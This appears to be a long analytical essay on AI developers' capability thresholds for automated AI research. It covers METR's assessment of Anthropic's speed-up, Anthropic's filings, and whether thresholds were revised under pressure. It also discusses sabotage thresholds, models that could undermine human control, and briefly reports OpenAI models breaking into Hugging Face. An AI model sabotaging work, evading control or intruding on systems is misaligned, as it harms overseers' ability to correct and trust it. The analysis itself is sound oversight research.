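The effect of false alarms on the people who issue warnings is easier to see. In Colombia, officials refused to risk a false alarm, and WHO worried that declaring an Ebola emergency would cause economic damage. An AI company that has paused needlessly once may likewise demand stronger evidence before pausing again, even if its staff still trust the tests.

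### When an alert commits people to spending

Tying an expensive action to an alert saves time. Britain's advance contracts helped it get a vaccine specific to swine flu while the virus was still causing illness there, which had not happened in any earlier pandemic. Even so, vaccination didn't begin until 21 October, more than four months after phase 6. If the government had waited to learn how severe the virus was before negotiating, many people would have received the vaccine after the outbreak had passed.

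The drawback of tying contracts to an alert level is that raising the alert becomes a decision about money. Once WHO's declaration of pandemic phase 6 could activate vaccine contracts, critics had a reason to ask who profited from it, and WHO's scientific judgement came under suspicion even though its review committee found nothing improper.

Officials may also delay raising an alert because of the response it would trigger. When Sinabung, in Indonesia, sent ash 7 to 10 kilometres into the air in 2013, the national observatory did not raise the alert to its highest level, because few people on the ground were in danger. Winson and colleagues report that it waited until the lava dome was likely to collapse, so that evacuations would better match the risk. This was sensible for the residents, but it would have misled anyone who took the alert level as a measure of the volcano's activity alone.

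Hine recommends keeping the advance contracts but making them more flexible. Britain could choose to buy anything from 30 million to 132 million doses before it signed, but had less room to change the order afterwards. Baxter accepted a clause that let the government cancel later deliveries, but GSK, the other manufacturer, refused. The lack of a cancellation clause with GSK therefore contributed as much to the surplus as the trigger did. An AI developer could similarly start work on a precaution as soon as a trigger fires, while keeping the option to stop if the danger recedes.

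### Assessing the danger and deciding what to do

In many volcano alert systems, scientists estimate what the volcano may do, and civil authorities decide whether to evacuate. Komorowski and colleagues say that scientists are not responsible for calling an evacuation or managing the crisis. Scientists are not experts on the cost of closing a port, and they have less reason to skew a forecast if someone else has to act on it. Officials can order an evacuation at a 40% chance of eruption, so scientists don't need to overstate the risk to justify one.

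The division of roles does not work by itself. At Nevado del Ruiz, scientists identified the danger, but officials did not act on it in time. On Guadeloupe, officials had no agreed assessment to act on, only the opposing views of a few confident experts. Sinabung suggests that assessors think about the consequences whatever their formal role. In two countries that Winson and colleagues compared, alerts were more often appropriate at volcanoes with more people living nearby, which is some evidence that observatories there also had the risk to residents in mind.

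It helps when scientists publish a forecast as a probability before officials decide. In the Guadeloupe reconstruction, a published estimate of 40%, with its range of uncertainty, would have supported the August evacuation and given officials a reason to review it as the estimate changed. It would also have made clear that there was an even chance of no eruption, so a quiet volcano would not have looked like proof of incompetence.

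AI developers mostly combine the jobs of assessing the risk and deciding how to respond. The company runs the tests, decides whether a threshold has been met and bears the consequences if it has. An outside assessor such as METR can provide a separate estimate, but only if it has access to the evidence, and the company still decides what to do.

### Where the comparison breaks down

An AI company may use its best model both to improve its tests and to build the next model, so the time available can shrink while the assessors are still working. Volcano monitoring differs in this respect, because studying a volcano does not make it erupt sooner.

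An AI company also has a financial incentive to raise the alarm late, because it can earn a great deal from the capability its own trigger is meant to detect. WHO's advisers faced suspicion over much weaker financial links. Observatories earn nothing from an eruption, yet they still raised the alarm late or not at all for nearly 80% of eruptions.

Evacuating people does not stop an eruption, whereas a developer that pauses may prevent the event it was worried about. Pandemics fall in between, because vaccines and isolation can slow a virus. Volcanologists can also check their methods against hundreds of past eruptions, while AI developers have no such record.

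## How developers applied the thresholds in 2025 and 2026

AI developers have about 18 months of experience with these thresholds, and the best-documented cases are at Anthropic. In May 2025, the company was testing whether its models could do a new hire's job. In November 2026, it declared that it had met its threshold for doubled progress. Between those dates, its original tests stopped being useful, and it came to rely first on staff opinions and later on trends and forecasts.

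### Ruling out the entry-level researcher

For the Claude Opus 4 series, Anthropic began with research tasks that a computer could score, and estimated how many hours an expert would need to reach a given score. One task was to speed up a low-level program that runs on AI chips. Anthropic equated a 300-fold speed-up with 40 hours of expert work. The system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's February 2026 document on the model's abilities and safety tests, reported that the model achieved a 427-fold speed-up. With Anthropic's standard tools, the model managed less than half of that, so the choice of tools could have hidden a good part of its ability.

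By then the tests were close to saturation, meaning that models scored so high that further gains in ability would barely show. A low score had been good evidence that a model could not do a junior researcher's job. A high score settled much less, because the job is more than a series of 40-hour tasks with clear goals. Anthropic therefore asked its own technical staff, and reported the answers in its system cards:

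| | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Staff surveyed | 18 | 16 |
| Thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher | 0 | 0 |
| Median productivity gain they reported | 100% | 100% |
| Mean productivity gain they reported | 220% | 152% |

In 2026, respondents were asked a fairly lenient question, whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement within three months if given better tools. None thought it could, although their individual estimates of the productivity gain ranged from 30% to 700%.

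The two halves of the survey support different conclusions. A critic of the November survey, quoted in *wunan's Shortform*, thought Anthropic had provided very little evidence against an imminent and dramatic acceleration, but also suspected that the reported gains were inflated. There is good reason to suspect this, because in a trial that METR ran in 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer on their tasks when they could use AI, yet believed it had made them 20% faster. Models have since improved so much that the slowdown is out of date, but people may be no better at judging their own speed.

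The unanimous "no" is more convincing, since judging whether a model could replace a colleague is easier than putting a percentage on one's own output. But it comes from only 16 people, and even if Anthropic had picked them at random, the result would be consistent with up to about 17% of its technical staff thinking the model could do the job.

When Anthropic released Opus 4.5, it promised to write a sabotage risk report for every more capable model, to the standard required by the entry-level threshold. This made it less important to determine whether a model had crossed the threshold, because Anthropic would meet the requirement either way. Anthropic dropped the threshold later in February without ever declaring that a model had crossed it.

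METR's review of the February risk report came out in May. In the report, Anthropic had argued that the catastrophic risk from Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, automating research in any field was very low. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. Besides objecting to the survey's size and framing, it found that the answer options were too coarse and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". It recommended a larger survey and more leading indicators.

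The missing answer hardly matters statistically, because 15 people saying "no" is about as informative as 16. A more serious problem is that METR relied on evidence that emerged after the model's release to agree that the risk was very low. This evidence included METR's own tests and the absence of any public report that Opus 4.6 had automated a key field. On the report's evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed. Later evidence is a reasonable basis for judging a past decision, but a developer doesn't have it when deciding whether a release is safe.

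Outsiders could not easily check Anthropic's argument. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the company relied substantially on unpublished evidence, including internal research tests and monitoring for signs of acceleration. METR had seen some of this evidence through other work with Anthropic.

### Just under a factor of two

Anthropic's doubling threshold required evidence of how much AI was helping, and estimates of this varied widely in the first half of 2026. *My picture of the present in AI*, a post written shortly before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, estimated that AI was speeding up research engineering at Anthropic and OpenAI by about 1.6 times, up from 1.4 times at the start of the year. In June, Fortune (2026) reported Anthropic's own figure that its engineers were shipping roughly eight times as much code.

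Kwa argues that this eightfold output makes it plausible that Anthropic's researchers are more than twice as productive, though some colleagues at METR disagree. In the earlier example, where coding took only half of working time, faster coding alone could at most double output. Eightfold output therefore means that AI has sped up the other work too, that people now do less of it for each piece of code, or that much of the extra code is worth little. Only the first clearly means that research has sped up. Even a true doubling of productivity might speed up AI progress by only about a fifth.

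Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August, was its first since it revised the doubling threshold in July. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic kept its rating of the risk from automated research at "low", but was noticeably less confident in that rating because its best task-based tests had saturated.

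Anthropic's private report was less definite than the public version. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2, and that Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". That seems right, because nobody can measure the pace of AI research to within 0.03, and a reader of the public version could easily have pictured a factor of 1.3.

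METR concluded in November that Anthropic had plausibly crossed the threshold by 15 July, the date of the models that the report covered. However, Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards the threshold not having been crossed by then. The August report also attributed the 2025 speed-up mainly to causes other than AI, though it described Anthropic's models as a key factor in sustaining the faster pace.

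Anthropic was similarly reassuring when it released Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September. In its *System Card* (2026), the company judged that the model "remains well below the capability of our human researchers and engineers". This judgment rules out full replacement of researchers, but not a doubling of the pace of progress. The company also described the model's ability to accelerate research as "in line with current trends", which offers little reassurance if the trend itself has become steeper.

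METR also tested Mythos 5.1, and Anthropic cited the results as consistent with its own view. METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. It also had ten business days to run a few tests of its own, including having the model write up a piece of open-ended research and train a small language model as fast as possible on a limited budget. This was enough to catch a model that could replace the company's staff, but ten days of testing one model might not reveal a change in the whole company's pace.

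### How METR measured the speed-up

METR had much more information for the assessment it published on 5 November. Its staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. Anthropic also showed them forecasts for a future model. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse the data. Lorica adds that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or its unreleased models.

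The main public measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR plotted the models' scores against time and divided the slope since October 2025 by the slope before it to get the speed multiple. Scores have recently risen by about 29 points a year, so a multiple of 1.9 implies that they rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025.

The result depends a good deal on which models the analysis includes and what shape of trend it assumes:

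| Analysis | Speed multiple |
|---|---|
| METR's main estimate, Anthropic's models only | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR's alternative ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| METR's estimate with models from all developers | 1.4 |
| One-off jump when the first Mythos model arrived, then a steeper slope | 1.63 |

The 1.4 figure casts doubt on the 1.9. METR suggests that Anthropic's own figures may understate its earlier progress, which would make 1.9 too high, or that other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, so that their scores are a poor guide to how fast Anthropic has improved.

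The last row comes from *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong reanalysis of METR's chart. Mythos was a new and more capable line of models, so its arrival could have raised the scores once without changing the pace afterwards. METR's data count against a jump alone, but dprkay finds that a jump followed by moderately faster growth fits quite well. The distinction matters because a jump that has already happened is weak evidence about next year's pace. Mowshowitz similarly observes that the public models alone could suggest a single step at Mythos and no other change of pace. Including the later internal models makes that reading hard to maintain and raises the estimate to 1.9, from the roughly 1.7 that Anthropic gave in an earlier system card.

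METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. Its guess, which it calls substantially uncertain, is that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up. This figure has a large effect on whether Anthropic has met its threshold. Suppose that the old pace was 1 and the current pace is 2:

pace without AI = 1 + 20% of the increase = 1.2

pace needed to meet the threshold = 2 × 1.2 = 2.4

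Anthropic's threshold is met when its progress is twice as fast as both its earlier pace and the pace it would expect now without AI. On METR's central numbers, AI is making progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be, so the company had not yet observed a doubling. Cotra compares the current pace only with the earlier one, and concluded that the pace had doubled. The two methods would agree if AI were responsible for the whole increase. The answer therefore depends on a guess about how much of the increase AI caused, and Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for its guess.

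Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove information that could accelerate other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Mowshowitz thinks METR is implying that the private case is stronger than the public one. It may be, but METR also writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations remain very unsure how to combine it. Publishing all of it would help outsiders check the work, though it might not resolve the disagreement.

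The index is also limited because it mostly measures tasks with clear answers. In November, METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure. Their update includes tasks that require more judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff did not consider any of them useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results don't contradict a doubled pace on well-specified tasks, but they are evidence that the models METR tested were not yet close to fully replacing human researchers.

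### Three filings in 15 days

While METR finished its work, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and US law required it to disclose important risks. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, therefore had to cover the chance that AI would accelerate its research. According to Zinner, who compared the three versions of the filing, Anthropic first warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened.

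A week later, Anthropic acknowledged in its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that it had "in the past not identified" such an acceleration until after it occurred. It also said that it "may imminently meet" the doubling threshold. METR published its assessment three days later.

On 10 November, Anthropic filed a second amendment, having now determined that it met the threshold. It said it based this determination on the future models it expected and its "overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models. It also deleted a sentence stating that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

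One day earlier, Anthropic had released Claude Mythos 5.2 and seems to have reached the opposite conclusion in its system card. It did not think the model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The model also did not seem close to being able to replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers. METR (2026) had reached a similar view on 23 September, after testing an early version. It thought Mythos 5.2 was a substantial step forward on tasks with checkable answers, but unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research.

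Both statements can be true because the system card covers one model, while the filing covers the pace of improvement over a series of models, including some that Anthropic had not finished. A company whose research runs at 1.7 times its unaided pace can reasonably expect its next models to take it past twice that pace. Anthropic also had evidence from beyond Mythos 5.2, since METR's chart includes a later internal model, labelled Model 4, with a very high score.

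Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, objects strongly to the system card's finding because only days earlier METR had estimated the speed-up at about 1.9 times, and possibly as high as 3. The 80% estimate partly answers this objection, since 1.9 times the old pace need not be twice the pace without AI. The objection still has some merit because a doubling of progress is not a property of any single model. A company could keep finding that each new model falls short even as the overall pace doubles. Someone who read only the system card would not have known that Anthropic was about to declare the threshold met.

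The evidence behind the determination is also harder to examine than the evidence behind the earlier disagreement. METR could recalculate the acceleration that had already appeared in Anthropic's data, but the determination rests on forecasts, and METR lists forecasts for future models among the things it could not report. Zinner points out that Anthropic's filing doesn't identify the future models Anthropic has in mind, or specify how much acceleration it expects from them and when.

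### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI also started with tests that its models clearly failed. When it released GPT-5 in August 2025, it concluded that the model had not reached the High level for self-improvement. One test consisted of 20 problems that had each stumped OpenAI's own staff and delayed a major project by at least a day, which makes it closer to real research than most tests. GPT-5 scored about 2%. But a model could fail nearly all of these problems and still be a very useful assistant, so a low score is better evidence against the Critical level than against High.

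EconoTimes reported that OpenAI had rated GPT-6.2 Astra as High by November 2026. That rating is consistent with OpenAI's figure of three days of agent work for each day of human research, at least if most of the agents' work is useful.

In November 2025, Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached either of the company's research thresholds. It based this conclusion on RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering tasks that METR designed. Gemini 3 Pro did better than its predecessors on several tasks, but its overall score was still well below the company's early-warning alert threshold.

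More recently, OpenAI and Google have published data on how long a task their models can complete in real internal work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares these figures with projections based on benchmark scores. At an 80% success rate, the projected task length was 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Some of this difference may arise because Naam converts capability-index scores into task lengths instead of using direct measurements.

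Naam finds that the gap between benchmark results and real work is widening, and that the length of tasks that OpenAI's models could handle internally grew much more slowly from June to October than the projections implied. A constant gap would not matter much to a speed-based threshold, because benchmarks that always overstated task length by a factor of 33 would still show correctly whether it was growing faster than before. But if the gap is also widening at Anthropic, AECI overstates how much faster Anthropic's models are improving at real research. This problem affects work-based thresholds even more, because they refer to the actual job.

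### Did the trigger fire in time?

If Anthropic had already crossed the threshold on 15 July, it took 118 days to declare it. The August report appeared 30 days after that date, METR's review 83 days after the report, and the second amendment five days after the review. The total is about four months, the same gap that the worked example allowed between assessments and the decision. At double speed, about eight months of baseline progress would occur in that time.

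Most of that time did not go on waiting for data. Anthropic's private report already contained an estimate just below 2 in August, so much of the delay came from uncertainty about what the estimate meant. A reactor operator would not wait for a reading of 2.00 if the instrument could be wrong by a third. Using METR's 95% interval as a rough guide to the error, the top of the interval stays below 2 only if the estimate itself is below about 1.4:

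highest safe reading = 2 × 1.9 / 2.8 ≈ 1.4

With a threshold of 1.4, the trigger would have fired by August at the latest. It would also have been prone to false alarms, because METR's analysis of all developers' models gives 1.4 for a period when progress may not have come close to doubling. False alarms would probably be acceptable for a response that takes as little effort as better logging.

If Anthropic had not crossed the threshold in July, as most of the researchers believe, the delay was shorter. On METR's central estimates, Anthropic had still not observed a doubling relative to its unaided pace by October, so its declaration came early. Anthropic could declare early only because the policy covers expected doublings as well as observed ones.

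The words "or expect" may have made the declaration come about half a year earlier. If the pace was 2 in November and doubled every nine months, as on the accelerating path used to calculate margins, it would have reached the required 2.4 in a little over two months. Another four months of assessment and deliberation, as in the summer, would have put the declaration in May 2027. The estimate is fragile because the difference would be only those four months if AI were responsible for the whole speed-up.

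The wording did not guarantee that Anthropic would declare the threshold met early. In August, its central estimate was just under 2 and it could already have expected to pass the threshold soon, but it did not declare the threshold met until November. The policy leaves so much open about forecasts that both decisions were probably within the rules. Forecasts can also be too low. Mowshowitz notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, and a trigger based on that forecast would not have gone off.

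The remaining time depends on how much progress still separates Anthropic from full replacement. The table assumes that Anthropic needs eight months from 10 November to put its precautions in place, as in the worked example, which would take it to July 2027:

| Baseline progress left in November 2026 | Full replacement, if speed keeps doubling every nine months | Full replacement, if speed stays at double | Are the precautions ready? |
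|---|---|---|---|
| 16 months | May 2027 | July 2027 | Two months late, or just in time |
| 40 months | November 2027 | July 2028 | Yes, with 4 to 12 months to spare |

The trigger therefore left enough time in most of these cases, but little or no margin in the worse ones. If Anthropic had waited to observe the doubling and declared it in May 2027, the eight months of work would have ended in January 2028, too late in all but the slowest case.

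Some of the precautions may take less than eight months. Anthropic's August report already describes automated monitoring of how staff and models use its systems internally, and restricted environments for training and testing. Extending these to all critical AI development could be fairly quick. Anthropic also aims to make its own testers better at finding jailbreaks than all the participants in its public reward programmes combined, which seems slower. Security against leading states could take much longer than eight months.

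It is also unclear whether the eight months have started. In the filing that declared the threshold met, Anthropic said it was still "evaluating the implications" and that further reports would follow. Two days later, Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. When Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, it published a description of the changes, and the safeguards were in place the same day.

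## Why thresholds have moved as models approached them

Since 2023, Anthropic has had three fairly low triggers for models that work on their own: one for copying themselves, one for doing a few hours of programming, and one for doing a junior researcher's job. None of these is still in force. The higher trigger, for doubling the pace of progress, is still in force, but Anthropic reworded it twice in the months before its models may have reached it.

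One explanation is that early triggers were guesses, and developers dropped the ones that turned out not to mark a real danger. The other is that developers write their own triggers and judge whether a model has reached them, so they have an incentive to raise a trigger when a model comes close. Low triggers would disappear under either explanation, so evidence for one over the other has to come from the timing, direction and stated reasons for each change.

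### What the developers changed

Anthropic's original policy, from September 2023, had a threshold for autonomous replication, meaning roughly that a model could copy itself to other computers and keep itself running. Any model that reached this threshold needed ASL-3 safeguards. In an October 2024 update, Anthropic turned the threshold into a checkpoint that only prompted more testing and faster preparation, and added a new threshold for AI research.

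Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (March 2025) split the research threshold into an entry level and an acceleration level. The company also dropped a promise to define its tests for each safety level by the time it had models at the level below, explaining that thresholds do not fall into neat groups. It promised to reconsider the full list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

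Two weeks later, OpenAI cut its four levels to two, removing Low and Medium and keeping High and Critical. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says OpenAI kept these two because both correspond to specific commitments. OpenAI also listed autonomous replication as a research subject instead of a formally tracked risk, because it did not yet meet all of OpenAI's criteria for tracking, such as being measurable and severe.

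The largest change came in February 2026, when Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* dropped both the programming checkpoint and the entry-level trigger. It sets a threshold for AI that can fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large research teams. Anthropic would test for this by asking whether a model could fit two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. The policy also adds a separate threshold for models that could carry out sabotage because staff rely on them heavily.

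Anthropic reworded the acceleration test in April and July. Its policy page, last updated on 2 December, still lists the July version as the latest, so the company had not changed the test again in the three weeks after declaring that it had been met.

Google DeepMind, by contrast, added earlier thresholds to its framework, which it had published in May 2024 and revised in February and September 2025. The new "tracked" levels, added in April 2026, apply before a model reaches the existing critical levels. According to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis by a member of GovAI's staff, one of the two tracked levels covers weapons, and the other covers models with enough stealth and situational awareness to undermine human control. The second level belongs to the same group of risks as AI research, but it concerns sabotage. Google still has no tracked level for partly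 automated research.

### The 2025 renumbering

Anthropic named the two halves of its research threshold "AI R&D-4" and "AI R&D-5". The numbers don't match the company's safety levels, although they appear to. AI R&D-4 required ASL-3 security, and AI R&D-5 required at least ASL-4 security, which is meant to stop states from stealing a model. Critics said the renumbering made the lower threshold sound more demanding than it was. It also made a capability that had looked like the next one to prepare for seem further off.

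A more serious objection is that the entry-level trigger came to require no new security. Anthropic activated ASL-3 in May 2025 because of weapons risks. After that, it could have run thousands of copies of a model able to replace junior researchers without adding any protection against theft. If Anthropic had instead tied ASL-3 to the 2-to-8-hour checkpoint, it would have had practice responding to a research trigger before the stakes were high.

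Anthropic said the March update clarified which thresholds would need more than ASL-3. In May it added that the danger at the entry-level threshold was mainly sabotage by the model, which stronger security would not prevent. That is reasonable for a model that can do the work of one employee, but less convincing for one that could do the work of a whole department, because anyone who stole the model would gain that capacity too.

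Still, the renumbering is weak evidence of pressure. Anthropic kept the descriptions of both capabilities essentially the same. Only about eight months later, in its November system card for Claude Opus 4.5, did it report that the entry-level threshold was getting harder to rule out.

### How to tell learning from pressure

A revision looks more like learning than a response to pressure if the developer makes it long before any model is close to the threshold, sets the new trigger no higher than the old one, gets approval from someone without a stake in the outcome, or publishes evidence that reaching the old trigger was harmless. If developers were responding to pressure, we would expect them to raise thresholds shortly before a model crossed them, for reasons that applied equally well a year earlier.

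The timing of a change is the weakest of these tests. Developers did not have to decide what "fully automate" meant while models obviously could not do the job, so they will discover most of a definition's faults when a model gets close to meeting it. The direction of the change is more informative, because pressure should almost always raise a threshold, while honest corrections should sometimes lower it.

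The judgements below are rough, especially about how close the models were.

| Revision | How close were models? | Did the trigger rise? | Better explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024: replication becomes a checkpoint | Unclear | Yes, but Anthropic added a research threshold | Learning |
| Anthropic, March 2025: research threshold split | Apparently not close | No, but only the upper half required ASL-4 | Learning |
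| OpenAI, April 2025: Low and Medium removed | Below High for self-improvement | Lower levels disappeared; High remained | Learning, or simplification |
| Anthropic, February 2026: entry-level trigger dropped | Close enough to be hard to rule out | Yes for research; no for sabotage | Pressure, at least in part |
| Anthropic, April 2026: doubling reworded | Possibly close | Depends on the baseline | Either |
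| Google, April 2026: tracked levels added | Below its research alert in November 2025 | No, it added lower ones | Learning |
| Anthropic, July 2026: doubling reworded again | Possibly a week from crossing | Yes, if progress without AI slows | Either |

### The early revisions

The October 2024 change is the best evidence that thresholds moved because companies learned more. Anthropic said it had chosen the replication threshold to have some threshold in place while it worked out what the threats were. It had since come to believe that the abilities it first had in mind did not call for ASL-3. According to Anthropic's review of the policy's first year, the test tasks in the original policy were also placeholders, and the company had already replaced them.

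Anthropic said it believed its original trigger was too low, but it published no analysis showing that a model at that level would be safe. Later events do not settle whether it was right. Far more capable models arrived without a catastrophe, but in July 2026 OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. The break-in suggests that the general worry about autonomous models is sound, even if Anthropic was right about its original trigger.

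OpenAI's removal of two levels seems fairly harmless in the case of AI research. The company did not lower the requirements at High, and about 19 months passed before it was reported to have a model at that level for self-improvement. But outsiders lost a public scale on which they could watch a model approach High.

The same update does allow OpenAI to adjust its own requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. OpenAI itself decides whether it has met these conditions.

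### Two weeks in February 2026

On 10 February 2026, Anthropic wrote, as it had in November, that it was "becoming increasingly difficult" to rule out the entry-level threshold, and that doing so relied on more subjective assessments than it would like. Its policy treated a model as having crossed a threshold if Anthropic could not show that the model was below it. Two weeks later, the policy no longer included the entry-level threshold.

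Anthropic must have planned the rewrite before the February announcement, despite how bad the dates look, because a comprehensive rewrite takes longer than two weeks. It may not have planned it before the November announcement. Crossing the entry-level threshold would also have added few obligations, because ASL-3 security was already in place and Anthropic had promised sabotage reports for its new models whether or not they crossed it.

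After a model crossed a threshold, Anthropic would have had to check whether the model also needed the next set of safeguards, which at the acceleration level meant security against attacks by states. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build that in time without a pause or something similar. GovAI notes that every version of the policy before the rewrite committed Anthropic to pausing if adequate safeguards were not ready. The rewrite turned state-level security into an industry-wide recommendation, which Anthropic does not promise to follow alone. If pressure played a part, it probably affected the required safeguards more than the entry-level trigger.

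Anthropic's stated reasons are mostly about the response too. Its announcement said it wanted to reinforce what had worked, improve the rest and be more open about its decisions. The policy cites the danger of one developer pausing while others carry on, and says that fixed lists of controls had proved too rigid. None of this explains why Anthropic had to remove an entry-level trigger, since it could have kept the trigger and attached a less strict response.

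The difficulty of measurement is a better reason for the change, but it applies at least as strongly to the replacement threshold. Anthropic later admitted that this threshold, based on acceleration, was also hard to put into practice. The February policy removed two earlier or more easily measured thresholds, yet it suggests that such thresholds "may be sensible". The suggestion remained in July, but Anthropic had not added any for AI research.

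The new sabotage threshold is the strongest point in Anthropic's favour. It requires only a "moderate" capacity for independent action and subterfuge, so a model could reach it before it could do a junior researcher's whole job. The new threshold is no higher than the entry-level trigger for the danger that trigger was meant to cover, and may be lower. But the obligation is weaker, because the old policy required Anthropic to make a case that it had reduced the risk to an acceptable level. Under the new policy, Anthropic commits to describing the risk in its reports and says only that it expects to be able to make such a case.

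### Rewording the doubling test

The February test could be read as a doubling of researchers' productivity. In April, after readers pointed out the ambiguity, Anthropic specified that it meant a doubling of the rate of progress. Staff it surveyed for Claude Opus 4.6 had already reported a median productivity gain of 100%, so if their reports were accurate, the test would already have been met under the productivity reading when Anthropic introduced it.

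The clarification was fair, since the February wording was about years of progress. But Anthropic also changed the baseline from the pace of 2018 to 2024 to the pace it would expect without significant help from AI. If progress without AI had risen to 1.5 times the 2018–2024 average, the February test would be met at twice that average, but the April test only at three times that average. If progress without AI had slowed, the April test would be easier to meet than the February one.

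It is unclear whether the threshold rose or fell in practice. Anthropic has attributed most of its 2025 speed-up to causes other than AI, which suggests that the threshold rose. But Anthropic's current policy uses 9-fold a year as its example of normal growth, well below the 35-fold average the company had earlier estimated for 2018 to 2024, which suggests that the threshold fell. Anthropic called the April changes minor on its policy page, but wrote in its changelog that the new definition involves "some substantive changes".

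The July revision took effect on the 8th, a week before the date by which METR thinks Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed the threshold. By then the company also had a stronger, unreleased model. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic disclosed an internal model more capable than Claude Mythos 5. Mowshowitz adds in *Anthropic Risk Report* that this model scored 62.8% on a test of substituting for the company's researchers, up from 50.3% for Mythos 5. That score is well short of full replacement, but Anthropic is unlikely to have thought research automation was remote.

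Even so, the July change may have made no difference to the result. On METR's central numbers for the autumn, progress without AI was slightly faster than the old pace, so the bar would be 2.4 times the old pace under either wording. The revision raises the bar only if progress without AI has fallen below the old pace. For example, if it had fallen to 0.8 times that pace, the bar would be 1.6 times the old pace under the April wording and 2 times under the July wording. Anthropic said the question of flat or slowing progress had "come up in discussion", but not whether anyone thought it described the company's situation. If someone did, the change was far more convenient for Anthropic than it appears from the numbers above.

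One of Anthropic's other thresholds has also moved both up and down. In May 2026 the company narrowed its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons, from AI that significantly helps a capable team to AI that can replace scarce specialists. But it also lowered the scale of harm required, from far worse than Covid-19 to comparable with it.

### Who approves a change

As far as the published rules show, no outside body approved any of the revisions. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees meant to keep the company to its mission. Since April 2026 the trust has been able to request an outside review of a risk report and veto the choice of reviewer, but it cannot veto a new threshold. METR judges whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold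 but does not rule on changes to it. Google's framework does not specify who makes which decisions, and the company published its April update without the press release that had accompanied earlier versions.

Anthropic publishes each version with a list of changes and the reasons for them, which makes its revisions easier to criticise than anyone else's. It has also never claimed that its thresholds were permanent. Karnofsky's post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* points out that Anthropic always kept the right to revise its policy, and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones.

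Mowshowitz expects any leading developer to change or ignore a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and to act with caution if a model is plainly dangerous but technically below the threshold. He accepts that developers must sometimes relax their rules, or they would never dare to write strict ones. But he wants a much higher bar for changes made just before an expected crossing. He also thinks developers should sometimes honour a threshold even when it now looks silly, because otherwise the commitment adds little to the judgement they would have used anyway.

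### How far the record supports each explanation

Learning explains the 2024 and 2025 revisions well enough. Pressure probably contributed to the February 2026 rewrite. It came when the company could not easily rule out that its models had met the old trigger, and it raised the threshold for research ability and removed an obligation the company did not expect to meet. Either learning or pressure could explain the two later rewordings.

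Anthropic declared the doubling threshold met in November, under the wording it had adopted in July, which is the best evidence that developers do not move thresholds simply because of pressure. It could have waited, since METR's central numbers did not yet show a doubling relative to progress without AI. OpenAI likewise declared that Astra had reached Critical for cybersecurity without first rewriting the definition. But a developer has much less reason to move a threshold when it can accept the required response, and by November crossing Anthropic's threshold no longer committed the company to a pause unless it had a clear lead or all its competitors at that level had strong safety measures that it did not yet match.

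Developers could make future revisions easier to judge by applying both the old and new wording for one round of assessments and publishing both results. If Anthropic had done this in February, outsiders would know whether Claude Opus 4.6's successors crossed the entry-level threshold and whether anything dangerous followed, which would be direct evidence on whether the threshold had been too low. Keeping the old test for another six months would have required a few more staff surveys.

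## Matching lower triggers with cheaper responses

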